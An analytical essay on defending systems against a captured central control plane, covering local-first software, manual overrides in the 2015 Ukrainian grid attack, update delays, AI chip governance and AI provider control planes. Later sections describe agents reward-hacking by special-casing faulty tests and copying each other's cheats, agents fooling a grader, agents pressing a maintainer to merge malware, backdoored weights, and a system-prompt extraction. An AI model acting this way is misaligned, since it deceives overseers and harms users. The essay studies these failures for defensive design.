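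The best open-weight models are months, not years, behind the best closed ones. But most companies can't run the largest of them on ordinary computers, because of the memory they need:

memory for the weights = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

At four bits per weight, a model with a trillion weights needs about 500 gigabytes of memory, which takes several specialised chips. A model with eight billion weights needs about four gigabytes and fits on a laptop, but is much less capable. The capability gap a company experiences may therefore depend more on its hardware than on which models developers have published.

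A company could use a hosted model every day and keep a local one for emergencies. It would have to test its work on the local model in advance, because the weaker local model may fail at tasks the hosted one does well. An AI agent that runs on a local model may still stop working after a cut-off if it relies on a hosted search engine or identity provider.

Running a model locally doesn't make it trustworthy. Someone may have planted a backdoor during training, and every copy would then have it. Disconnecting the computer would stop such a model from sending data out, but not from giving harmful answers.

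### What a captor could still reach

The table compares a cloud application with a local-first one that uses end-to-end encryption, so only users' devices have the keys to read the documents.

| Captured component | Cloud application | Local-first application |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's servers | Read, change or delete every document; lock users out | Delay changes and delete encrypted copies |
| Vendor's update system | Run the captor's code for every user | Run the captor's code on every device that accepts the update |
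| Company's device-management console | Wipe laptops, while the documents survive on the server | Wipe laptops along with the primary copies of the documents |

The main benefit, shown in the first row, is that a vendor can't switch off or read what it doesn't hold, and neither can an intruder in its systems or a government that gives it orders.

Encryption doesn't protect documents from a malicious update. The program needs the keys to show users their documents, so the captor's code would have the keys too and could copy or erase the documents. Installed software still has an advantage over a website, which can send new code each time someone opens it, because a device can keep running an old version if its owner has the right to refuse the new one.

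Local-first software makes the last kind of capture worse. If Stryker's employees had kept the only copies of their documents on their laptops, the attackers who wiped the laptops would have destroyed the documents too. A company that uses local-first software therefore needs a backup that the administrators of its management console can't delete.

Theft may also be harder to detect when documents are on thousands of separate laptops, because there may be no central log of who opened them. The State Department discovered Storm-0558 by examining such a log for its mailboxes. Local-first software does remove the central database, which is an attractive target because one break-in exposes everyone's data. Malware on a laptop can read that user's documents under either design.

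### What independence costs

Disconnected systems get security fixes later. If staff bring updates in by hand once a month, they install a new fix about 15 days after its release, on average. Attackers can't reach a disconnected machine over the internet, but they can still get in through an infected USB stick or document.

Users also become responsible for their own backups. If 2% of a company's 10,000 laptops break or go missing each year, 200 employees will lose whatever they haven't copied elsewhere. Synchronising with a colleague's laptop protects against a broken disk, but a deletion may spread to both copies.

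Working together is harder without a central server. Kleppmann and colleagues found that direct connections between devices were unreliable on some networks. If Ana closes her laptop before Ben opens his, they can't exchange changes unless a server stores them. Users may also have different versions of the program, with no central database to define the current format. Nobody can take a document back from someone who already has a copy, such as a former employee. In 2019, Kleppmann and colleagues advised companies not to replace a proven commercial product with the researchers' experimental CRDT software.

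For AI, hardware is likely to be the largest expense. A company that buys chips for its own model has to buy enough for its busiest hour. If its staff use the model for eight hours a day, the chips are idle for the other sixteen. A hosted provider can rent its chips to customers in other time zones during those hours.

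## Local authority to refuse, stop or reverse central commands

Software that works offline lets people keep working without the control plane, but it doesn't let them refuse its commands. A laptop that has run for months without a connection may still carry out a remote wipe command as soon as it reconnects. To refuse such commands, people need a local override that the control plane cannot remove.

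Factories use a simple form of local authority called lockout/tagout. Before reaching into a machine, a worker switches off its power and puts a personal padlock on the switch. Nobody in the control room can start the machine until the worker takes the padlock off.

### Four kinds of override

| Kind | What people at the receiving end do | What a captor of the centre can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing | Reject a change and keep the current version | Send other commands that the device accepts |
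| Delaying | Install the change later | Send a change that stays harmless until the delay is over |
| Disconnecting | Cut the link so that no commands arrive | Rely on code planted before the disconnection |
| Operating by hand | Work the equipment without the control system | Very little, if the hand controls don't need software |

An override has to meet four conditions to work against a captor:

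1. **Enforcement:** The centre can't change or switch off whatever carries out the override.
2. **Notice:** Someone learns of the problem in time, from a source the centre doesn't control.
3. **Staff:** People on site know what to do and have permission to do it.
4. **Safe state:** There is something safe to return to, such as an earlier version of the software. To reverse a command that has already run, staff need a copy of what it replaced, stored where the centre can't alter it.

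### A setting that the vendor can change

Suppose a company's security software receives new files from its vendor every day, and a setting in the vendor's web console lets the company delay them by 24 hours. If the vendor accidentally sends a faulty file, other customers' computers fail first. The company hears about it, keeps the previous day's file and avoids the fault.

The same setting fails against an attacker who has captured the vendor's servers, because the attacker can set the delay to zero before sending a malicious file. The file then arrives before the company's staff can act, even if they are alert and have a good earlier version. The company has stronger protection if it runs its own update server, has its laptops accept files only from there, and blocks the vendor's servers at its firewall. But the vendor's program still runs on every laptop with extensive rights, so code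 from an earlier update could open another route.

CrowdStrike gave customers control over when its update files install after a faulty one installed automatically in July 2024, according to Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Will Give Customers Control Over Falcon Sensor Updates*. There seem to be no published figures on how many customers delay the files, or for how long. If CrowdStrike's own servers enforce the customer's choice, it protects against the company's mistakes but not against someone who has captured those servers.

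A delay also depends on other customers going first. If everyone waited 24 hours, the same fault would strike everyone a day later.

### The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three regional distributors in Ukraine. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* attributes the attack to the Russian state and reports that the attackers struck the three companies within 30 minutes of one another.

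*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) is the fullest public account of the attack. It was published by SANS, a cybersecurity training company, and E-ISAC, which shares threat information among North American electricity companies. The attackers had apparently been inside the power companies' networks for more than six months. They got in through malicious email attachments, stole passwords and then used the companies' own remote connections. On the day of the attack, they took over the workstations that control substations, locked the dispatchers out and opened the breakers, the switches that connect customers to the supply.

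They also tried to prevent recovery:

- They overwrote the software in devices that carry commands to the substations, so dispatchers could not have closed the breakers remotely even with working computers.
- They wiped workstations and servers.
- They scheduled backup power supplies to switch off.
- They flooded a call centre with thousands of calls, so customers could not get through.

The breakers still had hand controls, and SANS describes how field crews went to the substations, switched them to manual and closed the breakers. One distributor, Kyivoblenergo, lost 30 substations at about 3:35 p.m., which cut off some 80,000 customers. It had restored power to all of them by 6:56 p.m. Across the three companies, restoration took three to six hours.

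This override met all four conditions. The attackers could not operate a hand control over the network, and people could tell that the power was out without a computer. The crews knew where to go and what to do. The safe state was a closed breaker, because a local grid's physical equipment has static stability, meaning that it keeps delivering electricity without its control system until something opens a switch.

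Restoring the control systems took much longer. CISA found all three companies still working under constraints two months later. Control Global reported that they were still running the grid by hand after more than four months, although the attack had done no major damage to equipment.

### Whether other operators could do the same

SANS warned at the time that companies more reliant on automation might be unable to restore large parts of their systems this way. Marty Edwards, who then led the US government's response team for industrial control systems, told E&E News that manual control is easier for a company with staff in one small region than for one spread across several states. An expert in BRINK News' *Utilities Cybersecurity* said that companies in industrialised countries no longer have enough experienced people to send out. These are expert judgements rather than measurements, but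 arithmetic supports them. If a crew needs an hour per substation, including the drive, ten crews can restore 30 substations in three hours. Restoring 300 substations would take them 30 hours, and the company would need 100 crews to do it in three.

Three security specialists quoted by E&E News argued for putting more people and non-programmable controls back into the most vital parts of the American grid. They recalled an employee, "Fred", who slept at a substation and changed settings when asked. Cris Thomas of the security company Tenable called it "a step backward" to pursue manual control at the expense of digital defences, and recommended better patching and safer code instead. But patches would have done little in Ukraine, where the attackers used stolen passwords and the power companies' own tools, and investigators found no sign that they had exploited a software flaw.

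McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, reports that attackers targeted more than 30 water systems in Minnesota in late July 2026, and that the FBI confirmed similar attacks in at least seven states. The attackers seem to have picked controllers that were exposed to the internet, some with their original passwords. They didn't have to capture a central system, but they used the same remote channel that someone who had captured one would use.

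In Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, the treatment plant's pump stopped, and workers took manual control and restored the flow within a couple of hours. ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* gives a slightly different account, in which staff isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes. Residents never lost water, because the town's tower usually holds enough for two days. In Plymouth, a larger city, staff disconnected compromised controllers at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations and ran the equipment by hand.

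Other places had floods or lost water pressure, which can let untreated groundwater into the pipes. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) lists the ability to switch to manual operation among the factors that determined how badly each victim was affected. This supports the case for hand controls, but we can't tell how much difference they made without a count of victims with and without them.

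### Planning to disconnect

The Ukrainian crews were not following a plan they had built and tested in advance, as iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops* points out. Governments now want operators to have one. In *CI Fortify* (2025), the Australian Signals Directorate asks operators of critical infrastructure to be able to cut their vital systems off from every other network for three months while still providing essential services. CISA gave American operators similar advice in May 2026, with a target of "weeks to months", according to Cybersecurity Dive.

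Disconnecting everything at the first alarm would be expensive, so operators can do it gradually. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), written with partner agencies abroad, gives an example plan for a fictional electricity company:

1. Block remote workers from the control systems.
2. Block remote access from the company's own premises.
3. Cut all links between the control systems and the company's other systems.
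4. Cut the less important links to other companies' control systems.
5. Isolate the vital systems completely.

The company decides beforehand what will trigger each step, and keeps a printed copy of the plan.

The agencies consider barriers configured in software only minimally effective, because an attacker who captures the network's control plane can remove them. They prefer separate equipment that staff can physically disconnect. They also advise against allowing backup power supplies to be controlled from a less critical network. Following that advice could have blocked one of the methods used in Ukraine.

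Vendors' remote connections need similar limits. CISA recommends a procedure like lock out, tag out, in which the operator controls each connection and limits how long it lasts. It also advises companies to plan as if their control system were actively working against safe operation.

### The case against local refusal

Local overrides can be misused. If whoever holds a company laptop can refuse a command to wipe it, a thief who steals the laptop can refuse too. The company can avoid this by giving the power to refuse wipes to each office's IT staff instead, but those staff might also be careless or dishonest.

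Refusal also leaves known flaws unfixed. If the offices that manage 5% of a company's 10,000 laptops keep rejecting a security patch, 500 laptops stay vulnerable, and an intruder may need only one of them to get in.

The conflict is sharpest when the centre is trying to stop something dangerous. Aarne and Petrie examine it for AI chips whose built-in rules enforce an international agreement. If updates were optional, chip owners would install only those that gave them more freedom, so the rules could only get looser. A state could also wait until its rivals had installed a stricter update, and then be the only one still able to break the new rules. If owners could go back to an older version, a state could prove it had installed the update and then secretly undo it.

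A device can't distinguish a justified recall from a captor's command by checking signatures, since both can carry valid ones. People on site may be able to tell the difference, but they may also have reasons to ignore a justified recall.

### Refusal with a deadline

A time limit on each update lets people refuse a change long enough to investigate it, but not forever. In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, each update lasts for a fixed period, such as three months, and the chip locks itself if its owner hasn't installed a newer one by then.

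If every approver must sign each new update, any one of them could shut down everyone's chips by refusing. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest requiring only some of the approvers' signatures to extend the current update. The number required is hard to choose. If one signature is enough, a state could publicly accept stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones in its own data centres. Chips could prove which version they are running, but the state could claim that some of its chips had gone missing. If an extension needs two of three approvers, any two can threaten to shut down the third's chips.

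Ordinary companies can use a simpler rule that lets an office refuse a patch if it takes the unpatched machines off the network by the deadline. The office can then refuse without exposing everyone else, although it may lose services that need the network. CISA's three-day rule for the most serious flaws gives federal agencies a similar choice.

### Separate rules for stopping and changing

Stopping a system and changing it carry different risks, so the centre doesn't need the same authority over both. A change can make a machine run a captor's code, while a plain stop order only makes it idle. How much harm that does depends on the machine:

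| System | Can people on site overrule a central stop order? | Can they refuse a central change? |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen laptop | No, because the person on site may be the thief | No |
| AI chips under an international agreement | No | Yes, until a deadline |
| Town water pump | Yes, because people need the water | Yes |

For the AI chips, this arrangement would still allow a justified emergency stop but prevent a captor from installing new rules immediately. The captor could still halt every chip, which would be costly but reversible, provided the stop order can't also delete data or damage hardware. Requiring several approvers for a stop order would make it harder for the captor to halt the chips.

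The stop could also expire after a few days unless an independent body renewed it. That would limit how long a captor could keep the chips idle, but a dangerous system would restart if the body failed to renew the stop in time.

A central recall can't force the town to stop using faulty software in its water pump. The town's staff can switch the pump to manual control while they wait for a repair, so they don't have to choose between a dangerous controller and no water.

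### Training, spares and mixed versions

Training 100 field workers for two days a year takes 200 working days, or roughly one full-time job, which is a modest expense for a large company. Drills are more disruptive because the Australian Signals Directorate recommends periodically isolating all vital systems. A partial test can miss a dependency, such as a login service or clock that the control system shares with the office network. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, adds that recovery may depend on a licensing server, which would give the vendor unnoticed power over a company that had planned to operate on its own.

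Spare equipment has to be ready before an attack. SANS and E-ISAC recommend working out how many spare devices a company would need to regain communication and control. Replacing major equipment can take 9 to 18 months, according to Control Global. Companies that rely on suppliers or outside experts may also have to compete for help after a large attack, since many would need it at once.

Isolation also delays security fixes, because staff have to carry files in on removable drives. The machines that scan those drives for malware may also be out of date.

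Letting each site choose when to update also leaves more versions in use. If sites may stay up to three releases behind, engineers have to support four versions of a program. If two such programs exchange data, there are 16 combinations to test. Engineers may also have to adapt a security patch to each release, which slows the fix for everyone.

Some operators avoid these problems by never connecting their equipment. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told McLaughlin that keeping remote technology updated and secure would take too much time, money and expertise. Without remote technology, someone has to visit the equipment to check it or change a setting.

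## Control planes of AI model services

A hosted AI model runs on the provider's servers, and the provider's staff can change how it behaves for every customer at once, so a company that relies on the model has no equivalent of the hand controls on a town's water pump.

### What a provider can change

The weights and the system prompt only partly determine what customers get. Filters block some requests and answers, and a router assigns each request to a model. The provider also decides who may log in and which tools the model may use, such as a web browser or an email account.

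| Part | What a captor could do with it | How a customer might notice | Does fixing a version defer changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Change the model's behaviour on any subject | A new version name or different answers | Yes, until the provider retires the version |
| System prompt | Make the model push a message or avoid a subject | Odd answers | Only if the customer writes the prompt |
| Filters | Block harmless requests or let dangerous ones through | Unexpected refusals | Usually not |
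| Routing | Send chosen customers to a weaker or altered model | The model name in the response, unless the captor fakes it | Yes, if the router follows the customer's request |
| Tool permissions | Let an agent send email or run code | The customer's own logs | Only for tools that the customer runs |
| Account access | Lock customers out or act in their name | A failed login, or nothing at all | No |

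Developers who access a model through a programming interface can often keep using the same version by requesting a particular snapshot. Vaid (2026) did this with OpenAI's models for the experiments on AI agents in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*.

When a customer chooses a model by name, the provider's own servers enforce that choice, so someone who captured them could run different weights under the same name. The customer can ask the same test questions every day and compare the answers, but a model altered on only a few subjects would probably pass. Confidential computing could let the customer check which weights are in use, and running the model on the customer's own hardware avoids the problem.

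People who use a chat app usually have less choice. In April 2025, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI gave them a single default personality, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

### The Grok prompt change

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Grok's developer, xAI, said in a statement reproduced by VentureBeat that someone had made an unauthorized change to the bot's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to xAI, whoever made it got around the company's code review process for prompt changes.

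xAI announced three remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees couldn't change a prompt without review, and have a team watch for bad answers around the clock. It did not name the person, publish the altered text or explain how the change had escaped review. Grok blamed a rogue employee when users asked, but a chatbot's reply is not evidence of who edited its prompt. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change for an incident in February.

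The extra checks address the cause most directly, provided that the people who edit prompts can't switch them off. Publishing the prompts was less reliable. In July, Grok produced antisemitic posts, which xAI attributed partly to a line in the system prompt. Willison found that this line was missing from the history of the published prompts, which xAI updated by hand. He recommended updating them automatically whenever the prompt in use changed. As with logged releases, the record would be much more reliable if the servers refused any prompt that wasn't in it.

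The May change was easy to notice because Grok mentioned South Africa in nearly every thread. A canary group of a few hundred users would almost certainly have exposed it. If someone captured the control plane and told the model to slant its answers about one candidate in one election, the change would be much harder to catch, even with a team monitoring 24 hours a day.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o went through the company's normal release process and made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

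OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding answers that score well on several measures. For this update, it added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The company believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy.

Before release, the update did well in automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company decided to trust the users' reactions instead. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time.

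A larger test group would probably not have changed that decision. Most people who tried the new model could have seen the fault, but the test measured whether they liked the answers, and people often like flattery. Someone who deliberately changed a model's training could exploit the same weakness. They could, for example, make the model slightly favour one company's products, and users might still be happy with its answers.

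OpenAI began rolling out the model update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Changing the system prompt was the faster fix, but someone also used that method to alter Grok in May.

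OpenAI had not announced the GPT-4o update because it expected the effects to be subtle. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have used a trick to extract the model's system prompt and compared it with the one in use after the rollback. Outsiders could learn something about the prompt this way, but they couldn't inspect the training, which OpenAI identified as the main cause.

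OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, announce even subtle updates and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also said it would block a release over concerns about behaviour even if its metrics looked good. This commitment gives testers' doubts more weight, but OpenAI still decides whether to act on them.

### AI agents as operators

AI agents now help run and change these services. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an incident in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, the company's AI model, a little background and access to the cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the cause, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates it would normally have taken two to three days.

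Claude also writes most of Anthropic's code. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reports a figure of 90% from the prospectus the company filed in October for its stock-market listing. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), citing an amended version, reports more than 90% of code contributions in September. People still direct the work, and Anthropic said it did not expect to be able to let Claude safely build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision.

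Supervision gets harder as the volume of code grows. The average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If a colleague needed 15 minutes to read an engineer's daily code in 2024, reading 45 times as much would take more than 11 hours. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with Claude.

Anthropic has Claude read every proposed change before anyone can merge it. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, which skilled engineers had missed. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes another case, in which the reviewer flagged a change that would have broken a service's login system. The engineer later admitted that they would have missed it.

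These examples support using an AI reviewer alongside a human one, but they don't show that it can replace the human in defending against a captor. If Claude writes the code, reviews it and helps run the servers, someone who secretly alters Claude's weights could influence all three jobs.

An AI agent can also pressure a human approver. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* lists a case in which Anthropic agents coordinated while pressing the maintainer of an open-source project to merge malware. Anderson also warns that misaligned behaviour may be correlated across copies of a model.

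### How cheating spread between agents

Vaid's experiments tested whether one agent's bad behaviour affects others. The agents received programming problems with one wrong test, which correct code would always fail. An honest agent could submit the correct code anyway or report the faulty test. A cheating agent broke the instructions by writing code specifically to pass that test, for example by recognising its input and returning the incorrect answer needed to pass.

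In the main experiments, which used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of one another's code, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat, because the teammates were live agents, and a problem that tempts one agent to cheat is likely to tempt others. When Vaid planted the records instead, one accepted cheat still raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%. The starting rate was probably high because the agents had read that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In a separate experiment, 44% of agents working alone cheated after reading the same statement.

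Something similar happened in a Google DeepMind study where no cheat had been planted. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes 100 agents working on 71 open problems. After the group had correctly solved 37 of them, one agent found a way to fool the automatic grader. The trick spread through a shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved.

Models differ, however. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where Vaid showed it an accepted cheat. Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a company can't assume that one developer's models are always safer.

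In another experiment, Vaid had a copy of gpt-5.6-luna review the agents' code. It approved only one of 172 cheats, although it was the same model as the agents. But 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated, even though nearly all the cheats were marked as rejected. A cheating method can therefore spread through the shared record even when the reviewer rejects it. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop this.

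### Counting AI reviewers

Vaid studied agents that write code, not agents that approve wipe orders or releases. But an AI reviewer that can read earlier approvals is in a similar position, since a bad release may look acceptable once someone has approved it. Two reviewers that see each other's decisions shouldn't count as fully separate parties.

Suppose a release needs approval from two of three reviewers, and each wrongly approves one malicious release in ten. If their mistakes are independent, a malicious release passes 2.8% of the time. If two of the reviewers are copies of one model that always agree, it passes whenever the copies are wrong, which is 10% of the time. The third reviewer, a person, can no longer affect the outcome because the copies' two matching votes always decide it.

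A company could allow at most one vote for each model, but models from different developers can also make the same mistakes. Ghanem proposes measuring this by comparing how often a reviewer misses two kinds of flaw:

ratio = share missed of the code-writing model's own flaws ÷ share missed of flaws planted independently

Suppose a reviewing model misses 30% of the flaws that the code-writing model produces but only 10% of the flaws that someone else planted. The ratio of these rates, three, suggests that the two models share blind spots. A ratio of one would suggest that they fail independently. Ghanem notes that nobody has measured this ratio across AI systems that build, defend and test the same software. Even a low ratio for ordinary bugs wouldn't guarantee that the models fail independently when a captor tailors malicious code to both.

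Using separate companies is not enough either. IEEE 1012, a widely used standard for checking software, requires technical, managerial and financial independence. Ghanem points out that two organisations could meet all three requirements and still use the same AI model.

A company should count an AI reviewer as a separate vote only if it has at least a different provider and different administrators from the other AI reviewers. The company should start each review in a new session that doesn't include the other reviewers' decisions. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had not. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Human reviewers should also decide before they read the AI's verdict, because otherwise they may adopt its mistakes.

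### A provider with 10,000 customers

An invented example shows how far different captors could get when a provider combines several of these practices. Suppose an AI provider has 10,000 customers spread evenly across four regions, with five equal cells in each. That makes 2,500 customers per region and 500 per cell. The provider works as follows:

- Each release goes first to a canary group of 100 customers, or 1%, chosen from those who take updates automatically.
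- Servers install a release only if at least two of three signers have signed it.
- Each administrator's account works in only one cell or one region.
- Another 3,000 customers, or 30%, run a fixed version on their own hardware and choose when to replace it. They still keep their records in the provider's cells and log in with its tokens.
- Every cell and every local copy accepts tokens signed with the same identity key.

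| What goes wrong | Customers within reach | What this assumes | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A visible bug in a release | 100 | The canary reveals it and the rollout stops | The bug is rare, or the change skips the stages |
| Capture of a cell administrator | 500 | The account works in one cell | The cell's servers hold credentials for shared systems |
| Capture of a regional administrator | 2,500 | The account works in one region | Customers from a failed region move in |
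| Capture of the release pipeline, with a delayed trigger | Up to 7,000 | Two honest signers miss the malicious code, and it waits until the rollout ends | Customers with fixed versions install it too |
| Theft of the identity key | 10,000 | Every part of the service accepts it | Each cell requires its own key |
| Capture of one release signer | None through signing | Neither of the other signers approves a malicious release | One of them makes a mistake, or the captured signer can appoint others |

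If engineers skip the canary and change the system prompt everywhere at once, even an obvious mistake could reach all 7,000 customers who don't run their own copy.

The customer counts also don't measure how much an administrator could do to each customer. In an average cell, 150 of the 500 customers run a fixed version of the model. The cell's administrator could delete those customers' records but couldn't alter their model. For the other 350, the administrator might be able to do both.

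Failover can extend a regional administrator's reach. If another region goes down and its customers move in equal numbers to the remaining three, each gains about 833 customers, so the administrator could reach about 3,333 instead of 2,500.

The figure of 7,000 for the pipeline depends on how long the captor waits. Suppose customers with fixed versions replace them every six months, at evenly spread times, and the malicious code remains in later releases. Two months after the first malicious release, 1,000 of those customers would have installed the code, bringing the total to 8,000. After six months, all 10,000 customers would have it. Fixing a version only delays exposure, so it helps only if someone finds the problem before the customer updates.

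The signers could stop some of these releases by rebuilding the program from its source code on a separate machine. They can't easily rebuild the weights, because they would have to repeat the training, and they can't find a hidden behaviour by reading billions of numbers. Even if both signers are honest, their signatures may therefore mean only that the model passed its tests, as GPT-4o did.

If each cell required its own identity key, a stolen key would reach 500 customers instead of 10,000. Customers with their own copies of the model could also use their own identity provider. A key stolen from the AI service would then not let anyone use those copies, though it could still open the records those customers keep with the service.
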